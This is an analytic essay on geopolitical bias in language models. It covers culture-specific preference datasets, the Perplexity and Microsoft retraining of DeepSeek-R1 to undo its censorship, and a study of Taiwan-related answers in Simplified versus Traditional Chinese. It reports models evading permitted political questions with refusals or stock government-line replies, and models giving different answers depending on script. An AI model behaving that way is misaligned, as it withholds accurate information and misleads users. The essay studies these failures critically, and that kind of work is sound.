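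The team's training experiments show that more varied candidate answers help, but they used choices made by GPT-4o rather than those people made in Community Alignment. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as traditionalism, and trained two Llama models on these choices. The fine-tuned models fitted the chosen value better than the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when trained with the more varied candidates, but only about half the time, close to chance, with independently written ones. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value once it appears among the candidates, but each model learned one value at a time, so it doesn't show that the dataset makes a model more balanced.

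Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, did train on the human choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Community Alignment for one country at a time, then compared the model's answers to 900 dilemmas with that country's scores in a separate survey of managers. The fit improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. Training on their own dataset, which language models wrote from people's survey answers, reduced the error for all five countries tested, from 16 per cent for Japan to 28 per cent for India. When Indian evaluators compared the models trained on the two datasets, they preferred the one trained on the new dataset 62 per cent of the time, while Brazilians had no clear preference. The study therefore gives little reason to think that recruiting annotators from a country is enough to teach a model that country's values.

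### Cultural preferences for small models

A dataset described as cultural feedback can also rely mostly on models to choose the answers. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek et al., 2024) describes its preference data as based on feedback from diverse annotators and covering 11 cultures, defined by language. But in some pairs, the preferred answer is a safe one from a Llama model and the rejected answer is a harmful one from Mistral. In others, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers. Student annotators checked the test questions, which is different from choosing the answers a model should learn to prefer.

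The team trained three small models with DPO and with ORPO, a related method that teaches the preferred answer while penalizing the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to single questions. The general questions differed only in the name of the culture, while each local question concerned a sensitive issue in one culture.

| Model and questions | Before training | DPO | ORPO |
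|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B, general | 9.34 | 32.56 | 3.07 |
| Phi 4B, local | 35.64 | 56.40 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B, general | 17.69 | 14.74 | 3.07 |
| Mistral 7B, local | 71.96 | 38.67 | 2.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, general | 36.12 | 11.55 | 1.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, local | 34.99 | 14.11 | 2.17 |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent for Mistral, combines the starting figure for local questions with the final figure for general ones. The final figure for local questions is even lower, at 2.35 per cent. More worryingly, DPO made Phi considerably worse on both sets of questions, although ORPO improved it with the same data. The training method can evidently matter as much as the preferences.

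Many of the test questions invite insults, for example by asking how Arab xenophobia holds back new ideas. A model could score well by refusing to answer any of them, so a low rate of harmful answers is not evidence that it judges countries evenly.

### When two countries disagree

Suppose that countries A and B each supply 100 annotators, who compare two answers about a border clash. Answer X favours A and answer Y favours B. In A, 70 people choose X and 30 choose Y, while in B the numbers are reversed. Together, 100 people choose each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores that best fits these choices is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

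- A alone: ln (70 / 30) = +0.85
- B alone: ln (30 / 70) = −0.85
- both together: ln (100 / 100) = 0

Equal and opposite votes cancel out, so the pooled reward model scores both options equally, but this does not make the chat model neutral. With a gap of 0, the earlier formula leaves the chat model's log-odds unchanged. A model that favoured A by 2.91 before training, as Qwen favoured China in Bladon and Bent's test, would still favour it by 2.91 afterwards.

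Even this indifference depends on A and B supplying equal numbers of annotators. If A supplied 300 and B still 100, X would win 240 of 400 votes, and the gap would be ln (240 / 160), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, perfect training would add about 4.1 to the log-odds of X, multiplying the odds by about 58. A 60 per cent majority for X could produce a model that almost always favours it.

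Real datasets can be this uneven. *PALMs* (2026), which trains a separate model for each country on Community Alignment, draws 192,696 preference pairs from India and between 92,348 and 105,999 from each of the other four countries. Pooling all the pairs would give India about a third of the total weight.

Pooling can still produce a model that people like. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. They chose the opening answer of a Llama model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences 28.5 per cent of the time, against 22.0 per cent for the original Llama. A version that had also learned each person's own preferences reached 31.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from the pooled data.

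Part of that gain came from longer answers, and the two fine-tuned models also flattered and agreed with users more. When asked about a dispute between countries, a model could please both sides by agreeing with whoever is asking. Its answers might then look neutral on average while confirming each user's existing view.

Giving each country its own answer makes this division explicit. In the example, giving everyone the same answer, whether X or Y, satisfies 100 of the 200 annotators, while giving X to users in A and Y to users in B satisfies 140. But each country then gets the answer that favours it, and the 60 people who disagree with the majority in their country get the answer they rejected.

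The gain from separate models may also be small in practice. Oh and colleagues trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM. A general reward model, trained on broad data, predicted 58.6 per cent of people's choices on average, and training it on each country's own preferences raised this to 62.1 per cent. Their new method reached 63.4 per cent, partly by giving less weight to choices that strongly contradict the general model. This weighting is meant to keep national models from becoming extreme, but in a territorial dispute it could discount the views that distinguish a country from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that their separately trained models preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles.

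The remaining option is a third answer that presents both views. The votes for X and Y do not show whether people would accept it, because nobody could choose it. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues did offer a balanced answer, and people's average scores clustered around the middle of each scale. But someone who chose opposite extremes equally often would also average in the middle, so the averages do not show how popular the balanced answers were. Presenting both views is the most promising of the three approaches for reducing the geopolitical imprint, provided that neither view denies established facts.

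Of the studies discussed here, only Ryan and colleagues report testing how models judge countries, and the models they tested were not trained on preferences balanced by country. The other studies measure values, the popularity of answers or harmful language. PRISM would be a good place to start closing this gap because its participants often chose to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Researchers could add to those conversations a candidate response that presents both sides, collect choices from people on each side, and measure the model's log-odds between the two sides before and after training.

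## DeepSeek-R1 retrained by Perplexity and Microsoft

In early 2025 two American companies, Microsoft and the search firm Perplexity, tried to correct the political answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, by retraining it on questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Such a correction can be judged separately on whether the model answers, whether its answers are accurate, and whether it treats countries evenly. Both companies showed that their versions answered many more questions on these subjects. An outside comparison found Perplexity's version less accurate than the original, and neither company's published tests measured evenness.

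### How the original model answered

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its weights, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 would not answer properly. It openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of these failures. To the rest it gave a stock reply that praised China or restated the government's position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

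Some evidence suggests that the behaviour came from post-training. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model as R1, gave a refusal or stock reply to only 13.4 per cent of the same prompts. The comparison favours V3 because Naseh and colleagues had picked prompts on which R1 failed, but the gap is very large for two models with a common base. R1 also showed no censorship when the team asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. It had apparently learned the behaviour for direct questions, and further post-training could plausibly undo that.

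R1's censorship may also depend on where the model runs. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight models 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed clearly from the others' when it ran on DeepSeek's service, but not when it ran on Amazon's. Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, found heavy censorship in copies that ran outside DeepSeek's service. This unexplained disagreement is a reason to run the original and the retrained model in the same way before comparing them.

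### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in February 2025. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors for the company. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise prompts on those topics in several languages and ran it over its users' prompts. It kept only prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had agreed to let it train on, and it removed those containing personal information. This left 40,000 multilingual prompts, or about 130 per topic on average.

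Perplexity also needed a good answer to each prompt, including the reasoning behind it, and called this one of its biggest challenges. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company has not disclosed where the answers came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came from experts, news reports or another language model, or how the answers treated claims that governments dispute.

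R1 1776 was clearly more useful than the original R1 on some questions. eWeek describes an example in which both models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The original R1 avoided any forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of China retaliating with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

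Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but the company's test covered only evasion and overly sanitised answers. Human annotators and language models estimated how likely each model was to respond in these ways on more than 1,000 multilingual examples. A model could pass this test with fluent but false answers, or by taking the American side in every dispute.

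### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which it trained on far more data. In *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe collecting keywords on blocked topics, turning each into several questions and translating these into various languages, which produced about 350,000 examples. R1 itself wrote many of the answers and the reasoning behind them, with help from Microsoft's internal models. This would hardly work unless R1 already had much of the information its original answers left out. Microsoft's published descriptions do not explain how anyone checked the new answers for accuracy.

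The team added 110,000 examples on safety and on requests that a model should decline, taken from the public dataset used to train Tulu 3. These made up nearly a quarter of the training data. Training a model to answer questions it used to block might also make it more likely to help with dangerous requests, and the safety examples were meant to reduce harmful answers.

Microsoft tested its retrained model with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. It measured how many prompts each model answered, and an internal language model scored every answer from 0 to 4 for satisfaction. The figures below come from *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's page in Microsoft's online catalogue.

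| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

MAI-DS-R1 answered 3.2 times as many prompts as the original DeepSeek-R1. The announcement gives the improvement as "2.2x", which is the increase divided by the original's score. Its "2.1x" for satisfaction is the ratio of the two models' scores, so the two figures are not comparable.

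The satisfaction score measures an answer's relevance to the question, not its accuracy. Even stock replies seem to have received some credit. R1 scored 1.68, but if the average covers all the prompts, full marks on the 30.7 per cent it answered would contribute only 1.23 points (0.307 × 4). Hassan and colleagues think that R1 1776 scored lower than their own model because its answers often followed a template and were "sometimes not as relevant". They may be right, but Microsoft wrote the training data, chose the test prompts and built the grader, all of which could favour its model.

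In one published example, Microsoft asked all three models for the pros and cons of population control. The original R1 ignored the question and praised China's population policies. Both retrained models gave a proper list of arguments and named China's one-child policy as their example of coercion. Neither mentioned any other country's coercive programme, such as India's mass sterilisation campaign in the 1970s. The one-child policy is a fair example, and a single prompt can't establish a bias. But if the same pattern appeared across hundreds of prompts, the models would still get full marks on both measures, answering and relevance.

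### Conflicting results in Chinese

R1 1776 did much worse in other Chinese-language tests than Microsoft's figures suggest. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version in March. The model handled most contentious topics with more nuance than the original in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations by foreign forces.

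A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay on internet censorship. BusinessGhana reported that R1 1776 refused many of the requests when they were written in Chinese. American models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complied less often in Chinese than in English.

This is hard to reconcile with an answer rate of 99.1 per cent. R1 1776 left only about 30 of Microsoft's 3,300 prompts unanswered. If each of the 11 languages had 300 prompts, it left at most 10 per cent unanswered in any one language. Perhaps Chinese was not among the languages, or Microsoft's questions were easier than requests for critical essays. The grader may also have counted some official statements as answers.

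That last possibility matters more now than it did in 2025. Ozerov found in October 2026 that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. A test needs a separate category for such replies. SpeechMap, a project that tracks what models will discuss, has a category for evasive answers. China Media Project reported that, by SpeechMap's count, DeepSeek's own May 2025 update gave complete answers to only 2 per cent of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30 per cent for the original R1.

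### Whether the answers were accurate

Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with the original DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. R1 1776 answered all 10,030 prompts, with no refusals or stock replies. They then drew 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and a set written by GPT-4o. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 chose the more factual of the two models' answers. GPT-4.1 also chose which answer was closer to the one from OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

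| Comparison | Judge | Preferred DeepSeek-R1 | Preferred R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More factual | o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| More factual | GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| Closer to o3-mini-high | GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

If the judge had no preference, even the smallest of these margins, 349 prompts out of 600, would occur less than once in 10,000 times. One of the errors concerned Qin Yongmin, a veteran Chinese dissident. R1 1776 described Qin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. The original R1 correctly traced Qin's activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described Qin as only a signatory of the charter. The false details replace a less familiar history with the one Western readers know best. Frequent mistakes of this kind would amount to a tilt as well as a loss of accuracy, but a single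 example cannot show that R1 1776 makes them often.

The researchers had to overcome R1's refusals and stock replies before they had anything to compare. Someone who just asked the original R1 the same questions would have received the official line, so the comparison does not mean that its users got better information. The result suggests that R1 already contained much of the relevant knowledge, and that Perplexity's training got the model to answer but made it somewhat less accurate.

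The size of that loss of accuracy is uncertain. The judges had to pick one answer each time, so 62.5 per cent could reflect many small differences or a few serious errors. The judges were also language models, which can favour an answer for its length or detail and may lack the knowledge to catch mistakes about obscure dissidents. People with access to documents would be better judges. Naseh and colleagues did not include MAI-DS-R1, so its accuracy on these subjects has not been tested this way, although R1 helped write its training answers, which might have kept it closer to R1's original knowledge.

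### Can an American model be the neutral standard?

Perplexity presented R1 1776 as less biased than the original. To check this, Naseh and colleagues used o3-mini-high as their reference because they considered it relatively unbiased on sensitive Chinese topics. The original R1 was closer to this reference than R1 1776 was in 69.83 per cent of cases, and they concluded that R1 1776 may still be biased or may deviate more from neutral answers.

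This conclusion depends on the reference model, o3-mini-high, being neutral. If it leaned towards the American view, a neutral model would look biased, and one with the same lean would look unbiased. There is little reason to assume it is neutral, since another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, usually took the American side against China in Salnikov and colleagues' test.

The result also doesn't show that retraining moved R1 away from an American outlook. GPT-4.1 made a single choice of the "closer" answer, which doesn't separate political stance from accuracy, level of detail or style of argument. It may have matched answers on any of these, and the original R1 had already won on accuracy.

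The selection of prompts is another difficulty. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", where R1 and the American models all refuse, from "local censorship", where only R1 does. They discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 flagged as unsafe. This was reasonable because o3-mini-high had refused about 83 per cent of an older set of prompts on Chinese politics, many of which were harmful in themselves. But the filter also counts the American models' own reluctance as normal behaviour, so the study could not have found any political subject that those models avoided for reasons peculiar to the United States.

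American models are not consistently critical of China either. Fortune (2026) reported a test in which ten commercial models, nearly all from American companies, received the same requests for political criticism of different countries. On average, they refused 34 per cent of the requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same Chinese model depending on which American model they used as their standard.

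The choice of scale can cause the same problem as the choice of reference. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares R1 with o3-mini-high, but uses it as an example of a model trained outside China. GPT-4o, which was about 80 per cent accurate in a pilot, scored 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and for anti-American sentiment. On these two scales, an answer full of American propaganda and hostility to China would score zero and appear free of bias. Ozerov is more open about his standard, and defines a favourable portrayal of the Chinese government from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

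Using several reference models helps but does not solve the problem. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measure how far a model's answers are, on average, from those of the other models in a group. If seven of eight models share a lean and give similar answers, while the eighth is even-handed, the eighth will have the largest average distance and look like the biased one. Arbabi and Kerschbaum avoid this mistake by treating their reference models only as a basis for comparison, not as correct or unbiased. They acknowledge that most of these models are Western and that Eastern models might give different results.

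Researchers could use Bladon and Bent's swapped scenarios to check, without a reference model, whether a retrained model applies the same standard to China and the United States. The scenarios would not settle what happened at Tiananmen, because that requires documents and witnesses.

### Why this was not balanced data

Both companies used multilingual data, but it was not balanced between countries. Perplexity chose its topics because the Chinese government censors them, and Microsoft says it aimed to reduce restrictions aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Neither company describes a matching set of topics on which American models are evasive or one-sided. A balanced dataset would also include several countries' views on contested questions, or ask the same question about different governments.

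The narrower approach has a reasonable defence. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions about sensitive American topics to R1 and found no significant difference from other models, so its unusual behaviour was concentrated on China. Much of what R1 withheld was also documented fact, such as the killings of 1989. A dataset about China alone is appropriate for restoring such facts if its answers are accurate.

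The approach is less suitable for disputes about sovereignty or blame, which need several points of view rather than one company's answers. It is also unclear what the model learns in general. If most of the training examples contain justified criticism of the Chinese government, a model can fit them by learning the facts, learning to be critical whenever China comes up, or both. Examples in which China was in the right, or in which another government behaved the same way, would help to distinguish between these possibilities. The Polish model Bielik had a similar problem. Its training prompts all described Americans, but its answers for Chinese personas changed too.

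Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers about sensitive Chinese topics, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent came from DeepSeek-R1 and the rest from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The larger R1's share, the more the trained model departed from the reference models, and the difference was detectable after one pass through the data. An American company's answers can presumably influence a model in the same way, although a comparison with mostly Western reference models would be poor at detecting it. The experiment also shows that combining two sources in equal parts does not by itself produce an even-handed model. A model trained on both evasive and open answers may become evasive some of the time.

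The concern that Perplexity and Microsoft replaced one imprint with another is therefore based on how they chose their data, not on a measured American tilt. The name R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, suggests how Perplexity saw the project but is not evidence about the model's answers. The published tests cannot show whether retraining overcorrected, because a model that had become biased against China could score as well on them as an even-handed one. Retraining may also have left different tilts in different languages, since China Media Project found that official positions had softened in English but remained largely intact in Chinese. Ozerov similarly found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but the original lean could still reappear.

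Developers may not need to write new answers about China. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that honesty training on unrelated topics made censored Chinese models more truthful about sensitive ones, though no technique tested removed false answers entirely. This approach would avoid having a company in one country decide what the model should say about another, but it could only recover facts the model had already learned. A truthful model can also still apply different standards to different governments.

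R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 all have public weights, so researchers could test all three on Bladon and Bent's swapped scenarios in English and Chinese. To isolate the effect of balance, they could then retrain two copies of R1 on the same number of examples, one only on censored Chinese topics and the other on comparable topics from several countries, including the United States.

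## Statements about Taiwan in two Chinese scripts

Perplexity and Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had blocked, but neither published a test of the positions in the new answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, October 2026) measured refusals and positions on Taiwan's status separately. It compared two models, one from the American chipmaker NVIDIA and a Qwen model from Alibaba, with copies that other developers had altered to stop refusing requests. In the NVIDIA model, rewriting a Chinese sentence in a different script changed the answers far more than removing refusals did.

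### One sentence, two scripts

Mainland China writes Chinese in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional. Software can convert a sentence from one script to the other character by character, leaving its words and grammar unchanged. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in script to test popular models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found signs in every model that censored text had influenced the answers, and these signs were stronger when the prompts were in Simplified characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

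An earlier study, Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese. It reports that 15 were inconsistent between the languages. In its results, however, three of those 15 passed and failed exactly the same questions in both languages, so the number should be 12. The study did not test Simplified characters, but Ko predicted that they would produce answers closer to Beijing's position.

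### An index from Beijing's position to Taipei's

Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and, according to Domino Theory's *Is Sovereign AI Anti-Democratic or the Key to Securing Taiwan's Democracy*, belongs to the Kuomintang, or Chinese Nationalist Party. The October paper states that it judges statements by the constitution of the Republic of China, the official name of Taiwan's state, and by who actually governs the island. In this frame, the Republic of China is a sovereign state and not part of the People's Republic. "Taiwan" means the area it governs or is shorthand for the state itself, and "China" is not a name for the People's Republic. Ko argues that the constitution is a common reference because Taiwan's main parties all govern under it, but accepts that it is not neutral.

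The test consists of 22 pairs of statements, each in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. Sixteen pairs concern sovereignty, three concern the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and three are controls about other countries. In each pair, one statement fits Taipei's position or the historical record, and the other fits Beijing's position. Ko asked whether each statement was true, in three phrasings, and calculated:

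pair score = P("yes" to Taipei's statement) − P("yes" to Beijing's statement)

The index is the average of these scores. A score of +1 means a model always accepts Taipei's statements and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing does not look like a political position.

This is an improvement on the earlier benchmark's keyword rules, which marked an answer as failing if it contained phrases that Beijing uses. When Ko applied those rules and a related set to the new study's open-ended answers, 89 answers from NVIDIA's original model failed, but 64 of them never asserted Beijing's position. Some failed for saying that Taiwan is "not part of the People's Republic of China".

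The index does not measure evenness. Many of the pairs are factual, such as whether Taiwan's people elect their president, and a model that scores 0 on those is unreliable. But four of the 16 sovereignty pairs involve value judgements or predictions, such as whether Taiwan could defend itself, so +1 is not a perfect score either. The difference between the two scripts is easier to interpret, because a model should give the same answer to the same sentence in both scripts, whichever side is right.

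### The script gap

The table shows the index for the 16 sovereignty pairs. "Uncensored" refers to the copies altered to stop refusing.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| NVIDIA, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, uncensored, with system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

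NVIDIA's original model clearly favoured Taipei's statements in English and Traditional Chinese. In Simplified Chinese, it gave strong answers in both directions that nearly cancelled out, for an average score of +0.05. On the pair about whether Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic, for example, the model scored −0.84 in Simplified Chinese, compared with +0.75 in Traditional Chinese and +0.81 in English.

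The model affirmed that "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. This contrast overstates how strongly the model's answers in Traditional characters favoured Taipei's position, because the model affirmed the opposite statement, that Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic, with a probability of only 0.12 in that script. Since the model rejected both statements, testing only one of them is a poor way to measure its position.

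All four models scored at least +0.92 on every version of the three control pairs, which are about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and their scores in the two scripts never differed by more than 0.02. The models can therefore read Simplified Chinese well. Ko concludes that the gap is specific to Taiwan, but the controls are too easy to show this. One, for instance, is about whether Australia governs New Zealand. A similar gap might appear in other disputes that involve China, such as the one over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. The three Tiananmen pairs had a smaller gap of about 0.1.

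The Qwen scores also cast doubt on an explanation from the February study. In that study, DeepSeek's chat model passed five of the ten questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Ko suggested that its developer might have tuned the English answers as propaganda for foreigners. But the Chinese questions were all in Traditional characters. In the October study, Qwen also scored lower in English than in Traditional Chinese, but it scored lowest in Simplified Chinese, the script its home audience reads. A model designed mainly to persuade foreigners would be expected to score lowest in English.

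Ko ran both models in heavily compressed form, with most weights stored in about 2 bits each instead of the usual 16, so they would fit on one graphics card. Compression might change a model's positions, and Ko did not test the full versions. Compression may have made the NVIDIA model worse at Chinese, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the model did as well in Traditional Chinese as in English. Still, the results come from only two model families, each tested at one level of compression.

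### Refusing less without changing sides

NVIDIA's original model had refused only once in 243 open-ended answers, so the alteration had little to remove. The model's index rose by at most 0.06. The uncensored copy said "yes" more often to both sides' statements, by about 0.10 for Taipei's and 0.04 for Beijing's. When the question was whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, asked directly in Traditional Chinese, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A similar answer in a small pilot had led Ko to suspect that refusal training was hiding a preference for Beijing, but the paired statements showed that the model had just become more likely to agree with either side.

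Qwen changed much more. The original refused 26 times, including in 23 of its 27 answers about 1989, and the uncensored copy never refused. The index rose by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the version. This rise is about as large as Qwen's script gap, which was 0.29 before the alteration and 0.35 after. Ko's conclusion that script matters "by far more" therefore holds only for the NVIDIA model. Part of Qwen's rise could come from lighter compression, because the uncensored copy stores many of its altered weights more precisely.

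Even so, the uncensored Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. It called Taiwan an inalienable or integral part of China in 115 of 243 open-ended answers, down from 166. It now discussed the events of 1989 but sometimes used the government's term, "political turmoil", as if it were a neutral name. Removing the refusals weakened the model's tendency to take Beijing's side but did not eliminate it, so the two are evidently separate behaviors.

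Refusals and answers that advance the Chinese government's narrative can move in opposite directions as a company updates its models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested how nine models that can interpret images handle politically sensitive subjects. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 per cent, while answers that advanced the government's narrative rose from 4.8 to 33.0 per cent. The newer models were also larger, and the last had a different design, so the cause is uncertain. Language models graded the answers and missed more than half of the cases that human experts found in a sample, so the true shares are probably higher. Prompts in Simplified Chinese produced more answers advancing the government's narrative than English ones in all nine models, including the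 two from outside China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, likewise found that models asked in Chinese for help with political activities tended to deflect instead of openly refusing.

### The name of the state and a short instruction

Ko also reworded the sovereignty pairs, replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and giving the People's Republic its full name. This raised every model's index in every version, by 0.10 to 0.33. For the NVIDIA model, the rewording made more difference than removing refusals did. In Simplified Chinese, the original model's probability of affirming that the state is part of the People's Republic fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

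Ko offers two explanations. Mainland texts often repeat that Taiwan is part of China but rarely say this of the Republic of China, which in Beijing's view ceased to exist in 1949, so the official name may not trigger the usual claim. Alternatively, the name may suggest a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do. Either explanation would fit Bladon and Bent's finding that models preferred some invented countries to others because of their names. But using the official name barely narrowed the gap between scripts, which was still 0.49 for NVIDIA's original model and 0.24 for Qwen's.

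A system prompt, an instruction a developer places before the conversation, had a much larger effect. In four sentences of Traditional Chinese, Ko told the uncensored Qwen that its user was in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but should not present them as fact. The index rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the script gap shrank to 0.02.

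The prompt supplied the answers to many of the questions, so it was not a request for neutrality. Ko expects a prompt asserting the opposite to work just as well, though the study did not try one. The result shows that a few sentences can override Qwen's default position, at least on yes-or-no questions. The prompt does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the old answers.

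### Two possible sources of the gap

One possible source is the web text from which models learn Chinese. Ko examined 740,000 documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection of such text. Of those that mentioned Taiwan, about 35,000 were in Simplified characters and 18,000 in Traditional ones. Terms typical of Beijing's framing, such as "reunification of the motherland", appeared in 14.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 3.9 per cent of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat Taiwan's institutions as those of a state appeared in 4.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 11.4 per cent of the Traditional ones. The difference was about as large among pages with the same kind of web address, so it does not come only from sites registered in China.

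A model trained on such text could learn to associate a script with a point of view. But more than four fifths of the documents contained none of these terms, and vocabulary is only a rough guide to what a text argues. FineWeb-2 is also not the training data of either model. Waight and colleagues provide the causal evidence that Ko's count lacks. When they further pretrained Llama 2 on state-scripted news, it became more favourable to China's government, and the effect survived ordinary English post-training. However, they did not compare the two scripts.

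The other possible source is post-training data written by Chinese models. When Ko asked the two NVIDIA models in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, 8 of 12 answers consisted only of the sentence "I am a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers." The sentence was always in Simplified characters, even when the question was in Traditional ones, and it never appeared in English. It almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's post-training rather than the web, because it includes NVIDIA's name. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company used two Qwen models to generate data about the model's identity.

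This shows that post-training affected how the model handles one political question in Chinese, but not that Qwen wrote the sentence or that data from Chinese models caused the gap in judgements about Taiwan. NVIDIA says it used a keyword search to filter out material with nationalistic narratives, but does not say whether the search covered Chinese phrases. This study did not test whether generated data can pass a slant from one model to another. Comparing NVIDIA's base model with its chat model in both scripts would show at which stage the gap appeared.

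### What this means for balanced training

The country where a model was developed is a poor guide to what needs correcting. NVIDIA's American model scored lower in Simplified Chinese than the uncensored Chinese model did in English or Traditional Chinese. NVIDIA says its own bias testing was "constrained to English-language inputs", and the model scored +0.57 in English. A developer who tested a correction only in English, or only in Traditional Chinese, would also have missed the problem.

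Ko proposes adding more Traditional Chinese text from Taiwan to models' training data. Some is already available. *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, announces a collection with contributions from more than 200 government agencies. But if a model has learned to associate each script with its own point of view, more Taiwanese text in Traditional characters could strengthen that association. Scores would rise in Traditional Chinese, where they are already higher, and might hardly change in Simplified Chinese. Ko acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

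Converting training data to another script does not change its content. In 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, withdrew a chatbot after its answers shocked the public. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), a researcher had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on mainland Chinese datasets after only converting them to Traditional characters. Developers could instead leave out mainland material altogether, but Taipei Times (2023) reported a warning that a model could then have too little data and give more made-up answers.

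Ko also tried to close the gap without retraining, by adding a fixed adjustment to the uncensored NVIDIA model's internal activity as it processed each question. The only adjustment that changed the gap by more than 0.02 was so strong that the model began to fail the control questions as well. A different adjustment, based on the contrast between Taipei's answers and Beijing's, raised the index on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing it lowered the index by 0.07 to 0.11, so the method could be used to favor either side.

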